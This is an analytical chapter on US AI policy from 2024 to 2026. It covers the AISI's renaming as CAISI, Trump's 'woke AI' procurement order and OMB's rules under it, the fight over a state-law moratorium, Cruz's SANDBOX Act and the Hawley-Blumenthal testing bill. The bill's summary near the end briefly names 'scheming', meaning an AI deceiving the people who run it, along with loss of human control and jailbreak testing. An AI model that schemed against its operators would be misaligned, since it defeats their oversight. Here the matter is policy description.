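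On 20 December the subcommittee published its 17,019-page final report. Fox News' *House Weaponization panel releases 17,000-page report exposing 'two-tiered system of government'* (2024) reported that the subcommittee listed among its achievements that universities and other groups had shut down their "disinformation" research in response to its work. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading centre for this research, had lost most of its staff that year after congressional inquiries and lawsuits, though Stanford denied that it was closing the centre because of them. Republicans had objected that officials with power over companies could change what the companies published without issuing an order. Researchers could now make the same argument against the subcommittee, which had the power to subpoena professors and was taking credit for changing what they studied.

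## 2025: the argument becomes federal policy

*Censorship's Next Frontier*, a House staff report, made its recommendations a month before the Biden administration it criticised left office. From 20 January 2025 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and Trump's officials could act on the argument without passing a law. By the end of July they had revoked Biden's AI order, renamed the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and told agencies not to buy chatbots with a built-in ideological slant. They kept the government's tests for weapons and cyber risks, but stopped using the word "safety" for them.

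### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI on his first day back in office. The order was the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), between an order that had ended COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump gave no reason specific to AI. He accused the previous administration of "radical practices" in every agency and wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) had corrupted American institutions.

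That complaint fits the equity passages in Biden's order. But the revocation also ended the rules requiring companies to report on their largest models. Those rules concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Trump could have kept them and revoked the rest, but he may not have wanted to, since the Republican platform had also condemned the order for holding back innovation.

The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed on 23 January. In this second order, Trump wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He defined neither phrase and did not make either part of the test officials had to apply. They had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the policy of enhancing "America's global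 AI dominance". Under a literal reading, an agency could have kept a rule about bias if it did not hold American developers back.

Trump also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money and sign contracts, to revise two Biden memoranda on the government's use of AI. OMB issued new ones on 3 April. Neither January order mentioned AISI, so its staff did not learn from them whether the institute would survive.

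### Vance in Paris

Vice-President JD Vance took the argument abroad on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* reports that he began by telling delegates he was not there to talk about AI safety. The Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He then pledged separately that AI "must remain free from ideological bias" and that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".

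Authoritarian censorship of AI was a real problem, since Chinese rules require chatbots to reflect official values. But Vance was speaking in Europe, and Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, interpreted the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The R Street Institute praised him for rejecting European regulation that was both "risk-averse" and "speech-limiting". The EU's rules on online platforms give that description some basis, but testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is risk-averse without limiting speech.

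The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI development. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or AI-driven disinformation, Fortune (2025) reported. Britain's Labour government thus separated security testing from the more politically contentious kinds of AI safety four months before Washington did something similar.

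Axios reported in *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that AISI's own staff had not been invited to Paris, and that the institute faced cuts in the administration's mass firing of probationary employees, the recent recruits whom the government can most easily dismiss. Most of AISI's staff were probationary because the institute was new. The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, was targeting such employees across the government, so the threat to AISI is poor evidence of a campaign against AI safety in particular. The threat also seemed inconsistent with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who oversaw the institute. Fortune noted that at his confirmation hearing he had highly praised the AI work of NIST, AISI's parent agency.

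### New terms for researchers

The new administration's language reached scientists within weeks. AISI worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other groups, whose members signed a research agreement with NIST. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, relayed a Wired report that NIST had sent members new instructions to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The previous agreement had encouraged members to look for bias and discrimination in models' output.

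NIST had taken these phrases from Trump's second January order but combined them. Trump mentioned ideological bias in his opening remarks, and gave human flourishing and economic competitiveness as the purposes of AI dominance. In the research agreement, reducing ideological bias became the means to those two goals.

Smith called the change short-sighted, and her title indicates that she regarded the study of bias as science. Her objection is strongest for systems that make decisions about people. Researchers of any politics can measure whether a loan program rejects creditworthy Black applicants more often than similar white ones. But political slant is also measurable, as the studies of chatbots' answers had shown, so NIST's request was not unscientific. NIST could have asked its partners to study both. By dropping "AI safety" from the list of skills, it also sent a discouraging signal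 to researchers on weapons and loss of control, who had no part in the dispute over fairness.

It is unclear how much research changed as a result. On 11 April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, and raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape the study of powerful AI systems. NIST had long protected its reputation for staying out of politics.

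In March, Jim Jordan had asked AI companies for their communications with the Biden administration, seeking evidence that officials had pressed them to censor. Trump's officials were now giving AI researchers written instructions on bias as a condition of working with the government, which resembled what Jordan suspected Biden's officials of doing to AI developers. Jordan's suspicion concerned private companies' products, while NIST's terms concerned joint research, but some members of the consortium were AI developers.

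### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change by saying, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and added that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

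Neither part of Lutnick's statement describes AISI well. The institute had no power to regulate, and Lutnick gave no example of speech it had censored. Its original remit included work on discrimination and on marking AI-generated content, which Republicans associated with control of speech, but the White House had not presented either as a matter of national security. AISI's national security work was testing for dangerous abilities, and Lutnick kept that testing.

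The changes to AISI's work, judging by the duties that Lutnick listed, were:

| AISI's work | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Kept, as the focus of its evaluations |
| Voluntary agreements with AI developers | Kept |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Kept, with the emphasis on security |
| Reducing "harmful algorithmic discrimination" | Not on the list |
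| Marking AI-generated content | Not on the list |
| Sharing test methods with allied governments | Not on the list; CAISI is to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad |

The institute itself had lost the social half of its original remit. The list does not prove that every project on the missing subjects stopped that day, and other parts of NIST could continue them.

AISI's testing was based on separate agreements it had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Early access matters because a company can still add safeguards easily before release. Lutnick told CAISI to establish similar agreements and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security.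 As under Biden, a company could decline to take part, and the government could not delay a release based on its findings.

Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is not exhaustive, but it omits systems escaping human control, one of the three dangers in Biden's order. The word "demonstrable" may explain the omission. Testers could already show a model finding a software flaw, while in mid-2025 the case for worrying about loss of control rested more on laboratory experiments and argument. The word also fits Cruz's complaint in 2024 that the dangers of AI were "all theoretical". Either standard could lead testers to neglect dangers that have not yet been demonstrated.

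CAISI also had to assess foreign AI systems, including the risk of hidden "backdoors" and of "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI. Checking a Chinese chatbot for foreign influence may mean judging what it tells users about Taiwan or the Communist Party. Republicans had objected when officials made similar judgements about the political content of domestic posts. They could answer that the First Amendment does not protect the Chinese government, and that publishing an assessment does not stop anyone from using the chatbot.

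Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the reform. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described it for the group as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support. That description is largely right about testing. The group also lobbies for such an institute, so it had a reason to praise the reform, since praise might help the institute survive.

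The consortium took longer to reorganise. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption, and invited more organisations to join its more than 280 original members. It would have six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security that NIST said it was "restarting" from the earlier consortium. So this group of outside experts had stopped working for a time, although CAISI had kept its own duty to test for such weapons throughout.

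### The instruction to rewrite NIST's framework

On 23 July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which Trump had asked for in January. In it, the administration told NIST to remove mentions of misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework, according to Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI*.

The instruction was narrower than abolishing the framework. NIST's method for managing risk and its advice on security and reliability would remain. The framework was voluntary, and deleting a word from it would not repeal the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or any other civil rights law. A bank would still be prohibited from discriminating by race, but it would have less guidance on how to check its software for discrimination.

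The instruction could still have legal consequences. Colorado's AI discrimination law made following the framework a defence, so a federal edit could change what counted as following it. It is uncertain whether removing references to equity would change the outcome of any case, because the framework's advice on managing harmful bias is in a separate passage.

Misinformation proved hard to remove entirely from NIST's work. In 2026 the consortium had a task group called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. NIST said the group would work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, on solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. Intelligence analysts need to know when a chatbot is making things up. The administration seems to have objected to using misinformation as a reason to limit what people may say, but not to treating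 it as a technical fault.

### The "woke AI" order as a rule

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on the day the Action Plan appeared. He told an audience in Washington that "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", Michigan Public (2025) reported. The order gives three examples of the problem. One model, plainly Gemini though the order does not name it, had "changed the race or sex of historical figures". Another refused to draw images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third said a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

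Trump's order defined DEI in AI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating representation in images, discriminating by race or sex, and the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". He called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", borrowing a phrase that AI safety researchers use for threats to humanity's survival. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presented the order as protection from "biased AI outputs" that put ideology ahead of accuracy.

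The operative rule applies to federal agencies, which may buy only large language models, the kind behind chatbots, whose developers follow two principles.

- Truth-seeking: a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its output unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

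The word "intentionally" greatly narrows the second principle. Chatbots may lean left partly because of their training text, and a developer who fails to correct that lean has not clearly encoded a judgement on purpose. The order therefore deals better with a hidden instruction, like the one outsiders attributed to Gemini, than with the general slant that surveys and tests had measured.

Trump also told OMB to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or test results. Read literally, this would let a company sell the government a politically slanted model if it disclosed the slant where users could easily find it. The truth-seeking principle has no equivalent exception, but Trump told OMB to take technical limitations into account, and no existing model is always truthful.

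OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the executive order into instructions for agencies on 11 December, three weeks after Trump's deadline. It restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". A contracting officer who worked only from the memorandum would have a rule against ideological dogma of any kind, but the order's definition of DEI remained in force.

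OMB applied the requirements to every language model that an agency buys, however the agency uses it, including models inside other software. For other kinds of AI, such as image generators, agencies had only to use the guidance "where practicable". Gemini's pictures, the order's leading example, thus came from the sort of product to which the rule applies less strictly. The other main exceptions and limits were:

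- National security systems, such as those for intelligence or military command, are exempt, though OMB encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.
- Agencies need not apply the terms to a model they obtain under a free open-source licence, but should check it against the principles first.
- The memorandum does not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI, for example to draft its own office emails.
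- It does not cover rules for AI outside government, or general standards and tests, including red-team tests.
- It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Because of the exception for general tests, CAISI's work on weapons and cyberattacks stayed outside the "woke AI" rules.

### A vendor from bid to compliance

Suppose a software company wants to sell the Department of Veterans Affairs a chatbot that answers the public's questions about benefits. The company has licensed a language model from a larger developer and added its own instructions and filters. Any request for bids issued after 11 December 2025 has to include terms on the two principles, and the department must ask every bidder for four things:

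- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer says what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

The company can get the first two from the developer, which probably publishes them already. The others are ordinary parts of a software product. If a bidder has to do nothing more, its burden is light.

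OMB allows the department to ask for more, and suggests that it may need to for a chatbot that serves the public. The department could ask for the system prompt, particularly the instructions on questions where the facts are disputed. It could also ask what kinds of output the safety filters block and how the developer tested the model for bias, for instance with pairs of prompts on opposite sides of a political issue. OMB's list also includes any training done abroad and any changes the developer made to comply with a government other than the federal one. That would include changes for the European Union, which Republicans had accused of exporting censorship, and for California or Colorado.

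The department could also ask what the company itself had added, but the company may not know everything about the original model. OMB admitted that a reseller can supply only what the developer is willing to share. It told agencies to avoid demanding model weights or similarly sensitive technical data.

If the company's system prompt tells the chatbot to use whatever pronouns a veteran prefers, a cautious lawyer would see a risk, because Trump counts "transgenderism" among the concepts of DEI. The company could disclose the instruction and rely on the provision for openness, or argue that the instruction is a courtesy that involves no ideological judgement. Many bidders would probably delete the line before bidding, which is easy and avoids the argument.

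If the company wins, the contract should describe its duties under the principles as "material" to eligibility and payment. OMB wanted this wording to help an agency end the contract for default if the company refuses to correct a violation. The word also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment. A company that knowingly gave the department false test results would risk those damages as well as the loss of the contract.

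Six months later a veteran asks why so few Black servicemen bought homes under the GI Bill, the 1944 law that offered returning soldiers cheap loans. The chatbot explains that banks and local officials kept many of them from getting the loans, and calls this an example of systemic racism. Another user reports the answer as woke. Historians would agree that the first part of the answer is accurate, but "systemic racism" is on Trump's list of DEI concepts. The department would have to decide whether the developer or the company had deliberately built the phrase into the model, or whether the model had learned it from history books.

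The company might defend the answer with sources, instruct the chatbot to describe events without that term, or refuse to act. Trump required contracts to allow a "reasonable period to cure" a violation, so one disputed answer would not end the sale. If the company refused to correct the problem, the department could terminate the contract and charge the company for removing the system. Removing a chatbot linked to many government databases could be expensive.

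### Enforcement in 2026

OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and create a way for staff to report violations. Two weeks after that deadline, Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum on the legal website Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and providing only weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Both criticisms have support in the memorandum's text. OMB asks for the vendor's own tests, so a company can choose its questions and its grader, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done with the political bias tests they published in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that OMB was directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias, but the memorandum lists bias tests only as extra information that an agency may request. For contracts signed before the memorandum, OMB told agencies to add the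 new terms "to the extent practicable", at the latest before they extended the contract. An agency partway through a long contract with no extension due could leave the old terms in place for years.

The Pentagon produced the most detailed rules seven months after OMB's deadline. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported on 23 October that John Tenaglia, the official in charge of defence contracting policy, had sent a memo to acquisition leaders. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the order was "mandatory", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. He supplied standard wording for requests for bids and for contracts, which contracting officials may adapt to the complexity and risk of each purchase. A contractor has 15 business days to respond after receiving written notice of an answer that appears to break the principles.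 The rules also cover subcontractors that help provide the AI.

The response period protects a contractor better than a vague promise of reasonable time, because it guarantees a chance to argue its case. But under the guidance, the department decides what is ideological, and it is also the customer.

By late October 2026 there was no prominent case of an agency ending a contract under the order. Vendors may have been complying, agencies may not have been looking very hard, or the two sides may have been settling complaints in private, since agencies need not announce a notice or a change to a system prompt. Many existing contracts may also not have contained the new terms yet.

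### The government's right to choose

Trump defended the order in its text, writing that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but had an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

That defence has considerable legal support. A department can refuse a chatbot that lectures callers about politics, just as it can refuse a badly written pamphlet, because the chatbot speaks on its behalf. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family planning projects on condition that they did not offer abortion counselling. The order also applies only to the models that agencies buy, so a company can sell the government a neutral model and offer the public any other chatbot it likes. Some accounts describe the order more broadly, including a Michigan Public report that it bans contracts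 with companies that operate chatbots displaying partisan bias.

Critics still saw the order as pressure on speech. Brookings called it top-down censorship and a violation of the First Amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that the White House was trying to "strong-arm" companies into changing their models to suit its agenda. EFF also objected to the Action Plan's attack on measures against racist and sexist output, a problem developers had struggled with for over a decade.

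Their best precedent is the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. Congress had required groups that took federal money for HIV work abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck this down, holding that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

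Whether the condition is constitutional therefore depends largely on how a company would comply. If a separate system prompt for government customers is enough, the condition affects only what the government buys and resembles the one in *Rust*. But training a large model is expensive, and developers usually sell versions of one model to everybody. If a company has to retrain that model, the condition also changes the answers that ordinary users get, and it resembles the one the Court struck down in 2013. Trump's wording favors the retraining interpretation, because agencies must buy models "developed in accordance with" the principles. OMB's favors the system prompt interpretation, because it invited agencies to ask about controls that let a customer add its own instructions or filters, which need not affect anyone else. The rule is probably easier to defend as OMB wrote it than as Trump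 did.

The order's definition of DEI is harder to defend than its principles, because every concept Trump named in it is one that conservatives criticise. A model that steered users towards the opposite views would also break the neutrality principle in theory, but the order gives contracting officers no example of that. Courts are particularly suspicious of rules that disfavour one side of an argument, and in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment gives contractors some protection from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. An agency that dropped a vendor because of what the vendor's public chatbot said about race would face a much stronger lawsuit than one that rejected an unreliable product.

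Republicans had supplied some of the critics' arguments. Cruz had objected in 2023 to an agency judging training data for bias, and the House Judiciary Committee's staff had wanted the government to stay out of developers' decisions about bias. Under Trump's order, a vendor can lose its contract and have to pay for the removal of its product, whereas the promises that AI companies made to Biden's White House carried no penalty.

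Supporters of the order could reply that secrecy was the worst part of jawboning, whereas Trump published his demands and vendors know the terms before they bid. They could add that officials are now asking for neutrality, while the Biden White House had pressed platforms to remove particular claims about vaccines. They would be right about openness, which also makes the order easier to challenge in court than a phone call to Facebook. But neutrality depends on the officials who judge it, and Republicans had made the same objection to earlier officials who wanted to remove misinformation.

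A legal challenge would be easiest for a company that had received a notice, defended an accurate answer and lost its contract. A company that deleted a line from its system prompt before bidding would find it hard to show that the government had injured it, and the same obstacle defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Its users would probably never learn that the line had existed.

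## 2025: Republicans split over AI regulation

Trump could control what federal agencies bought without congressional approval, but he needed legislation to override state AI laws outright, and only Congress could create a federal licence. Much of that legislation had to pass through the Senate Commerce Committee, where Ted Cruz, now the chairman, wanted fewer rules at every level of government. Several Republicans fought him over state laws, and Josh Hawley joined Richard Blumenthal again to propose compulsory federal testing of the most advanced models.

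### Cruz against standards

On 8 May 2025 Cruz held a hearing with OpenAI head Sam Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and the heads of the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Cruz had opposed licences in 2023 and a bill for the voluntary AI Safety Institute in 2024, and now he objected even to official advice. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he complained that colleagues wanted tests for AI "discrimination" and government "guidance documents", which he called "seemingly something out of Orwell". He thought the many companies that supported such measures were foolish. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) quoted him as saying that "standards is a code word for regulation".

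Cruz's argument was mainly economic, although the reference to Orwell suggests a concern with thought control. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, that the American one was now more than 50% larger, and that technology and shale energy accounted for nearly all the difference. He blamed European regulation. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, pointed out that most of the EU's major technology rules came long after American companies had become dominant. Kraus thought Cruz had a better point about the 27 sets of national rules that growing European companies face. That point supports having one national standard for AI much more strongly than it supports having no standard.

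IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Cruz now appeared to oppose the kinds of oversight in two bills that the committee had approved in 2024, one of them John Thune's. Altman had also changed his position since May 2023, when he suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. By IAPP's account, he now thought the industry could work out the right standards on its own.

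### The moratorium on state laws

Congress had passed almost no AI laws, and states had begun to write their own. House Republicans responded by putting a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those state laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill in May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it before she knew about the AI provision. She then called the provision "a violation of state rights" and wrote that she would have voted no, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*.

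Cruz turned the ban into a condition on funding because Republicans were using reconciliation, and a plain ban on state laws had too little to do with the budget to qualify. The Texas Tribune reported that a state could use a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it agreed not to regulate AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk. If she was right, a state that kept its AI laws would risk its broadband money as well as its share of the new fund, and few states with poorly connected rural areas could have afforded that.

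Cruz argued that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country. One state's rules could have that effect, which is a real problem, because developers may find it easiest to follow the strictest law everywhere. The National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation supported him, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. He also had a precedent in the 1998 law that barred new state taxes on internet access. Congress kept renewing that ban and finally made it permanent, as Erwin recalled in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, an article for the free-market group Digital Liberty. But the AI moratorium would have reached laws on many subjects, not only taxes, and Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them.

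Hawley worried mainly about jobs. He asked The Dispatch whether America would still have assistants, accountants, lawyers and truck drivers, and compared the possible upheaval to the Industrial Revolution. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with a large music industry, worried about artists. She said in September that states had stepped in because Congress had "proven incapable" of protecting creative work, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*. Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were also among the firmest Republican opponents in the Senate.

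State officials were defending their own powers. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed it. In Texas, Cruz's state, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there, called the moratorium "federal overreach" and warned that it would stop Texas from enforcing protections against AI-generated child pornography.

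The Alliance for Secure AI, a group based in Texas, also saw an opening for arguments about catastrophic risk. It planned advertisements to remind conservative viewers that politicians on their own side, including Cruz, had once expressed alarm about superhuman AI "going rogue".

According to the R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, Cruz and Blackburn tried a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and clarified its exemptions, but Blackburn soon abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. He told The Dispatch that China was not regulating AI province by province and that a patchwork of state laws would slow the United States down.

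The vote exaggerates how many senators disliked the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, and later that month he told reporters it would "absolutely" come back. But the fight showed that many Republicans would defend AI regulation when it came from their own states. Neither side made censorship a prominent argument.

### Cruz's five-part framework

Cruz published a wider plan on 10 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), testified before a Commerce subcommittee. It was a list of aims, and Cruz had written a bill for only one of them. Its five parts were:

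- **Growth:** a scheme for waiving federal rules, faster permits for data centres and power supplies, and more federal data for training AI.
- **Free speech:** an end to government censorship, new AI goals for NIST, and resistance to foreign censorship of Americans.
- **State and foreign rules:** federal standards to prevent "burdensome" state laws, and pressure against excessive regulation abroad.
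- **Harmful uses:** action against impersonation scams and AI-generated sexual images of children.
- **Human dignity:** more attention to bioethics, and opposition to eugenics that uses AI.

When Cruz presented the plan, he did not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. In his prepared remarks, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he promised to counter censorship by "foreign governments". When he spoke, he referred only to "Government", according to the transcript in the committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). That wording also covers the federal and state governments.

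Cruz expanded on the domestic complaint that autumn at a hearing on jawboning. In a statement the Senate Commerce Committee published, he accused Biden's officials of having "volun-told" AI developers to let NIST test their products for misinformation and "harmful" speech. He said that laws in California, Colorado and New York continued the effort to control what information Americans could see. In 2023 he had made his speech argument mostly against the FTC, but he now also used it against federal testing and state laws.

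He had a point about pressure, since a company that expects regulation may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. But he gave no example of a misinformation test, and the AI Safety Institute had focused on dangerous abilities. Colorado's law on hiring, lending and similar decisions does little to control what information people can see.

Cruz applied the principle to Republicans too. ABC had recently suspended Jimmy Kimmel's comedy show after critical comments from Brendan Carr, the Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Cruz had publicly criticised Carr, and he wrote in the statement that no official of either party should engage in jawboning. He promised a bill on the subject but did not mention Trump's "woke AI" order, under which a company can lose a federal contract over its model's answers. Erwin, who wanted to protect language models from jawboning,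 conceded that Trump would not let the practice "die out completely".

### How a company would get a waiver

Cruz had a bill ready, the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while officials watch. Britain set one up for financial technology in 2016, and Utah has one for AI.

Take a company that runs driverless trucks. A federal safety rule requires the driver of a truck that has stopped on a highway to put out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, and this truck has no driver. Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), the company would go through these steps:

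1. It applies to the director of OSTP. It identifies the rule, explains why it needs a waiver, describes the foreseeable risks and says how it would reduce them, perhaps with flashing lights on the cab. It also has to argue that the benefits outweigh the risks.
2. Within 14 days the director sends the application to the agency that enforces the rule.
3. The agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. It weighs the benefits against risks to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. If it misses the deadline, the director presumes that it has no objection.
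4. If the agency refuses, it has to give reasons. The company can appeal to the director, who can overrule the agency.
5. The company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks. It must report any harmful incident within 72 hours and tell the public that it is taking part in the scheme.
6. The waiver lasts two years. The company can ask for four renewals, which makes ten years in all, and the director must agree unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and can't put that right.

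The truck is a good example for Cruz, because the rule protects other motorists and the company may have a better way to protect them. Kraus noted that many transport rules assume a human operator. Cruz also told the September hearing that the sandbox was "not a free pass" and that companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. That was true of Acts of Congress, which the director could not waive, and consumers would keep their right to sue. But the company would not have to follow the rule it had asked to have waived. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Roll Call that the bill would give companies "hall passes" from rules that protect the public.

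Credit is a harder case than trucks. According to Kraus, the US Chamber of Commerce wanted the government to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they have refused someone credit, because some AI models are difficult to interpret. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. A family that cannot buy a house because of a software error has suffered no such harm, so the agency would have to treat the risk as an unfair practice or leave it out. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still entitle the family to specific reasons for the refusal, since a waiver could relax only the regulations made under the act.

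The bill would have moved much power from specialist agencies to the White House. OSTP's director could apply for waivers on his own initiative and, Kraus pointed out, decide the appeal if an agency turned him down. Each year he would also recommend rules for Congress to amend or repeal by simple majority in both chambers.

The bill does not list speech as a ground for a waiver, but it could have weakened a future licensing system. It covers "licensing, or authorization requirements" in agency rules, including rules that Congress has ordered an agency to write. If Congress passed a licensing law and left the details to an agency, as it often does, a developer could ask the White House to suspend the agency's requirements.

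### A testing bill in place of a licence

On 29 September, less than three weeks after Cruz introduced his bill, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, so Cruz controlled whether it advanced.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers would also have to hand over a model's code, weights, training data and design details on request.

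The department's testers would estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of human control, use as a weapon by hostile states or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also covers serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The testers would use the methods of skilled attackers, including jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). They would then give the developer a formal report.

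A developer that did not take part, or withheld material, could not release its model, even as a free download, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The fine would apply even if the developer never released the model.

But the bill has no pass mark. A developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly in the tests, and the department would have no power to stop it. The main differences from the 2023 outline are:

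| | 2023 outline | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An outline of about 500 words | A bill with definitions and penalties |
| Scope | "Sophisticated general-purpose" models, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Systems above 10²⁶ training operations, whatever their use |
| Overseer | A new independent body | The Energy Department |
| Condition for release | Apparently a licence, though the timing was unclear | Taking part in the programme and supplying information |
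| Power to refuse | Implied, with no grounds given | None over a developer that complies |
| Penalty | Unspecified | At least $1 million a day |
| Lawsuits | A right to sue, and no Section 230 protection for AI | No provision |
| Openness | A public database of models and incidents | Classified testing, with annual advice to Congress |
| Duration | No end date | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

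Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before release. The senators probably intended that, but the text directs the department to "offer" testing and does not specify whether the tests must finish before a release. If officials required tests to finish first, a slow test could delay a product much as a licence application would.

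Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. The bill provides some support for that prediction. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations including "licensing requirements". The Republican senator's bill would also have the department develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

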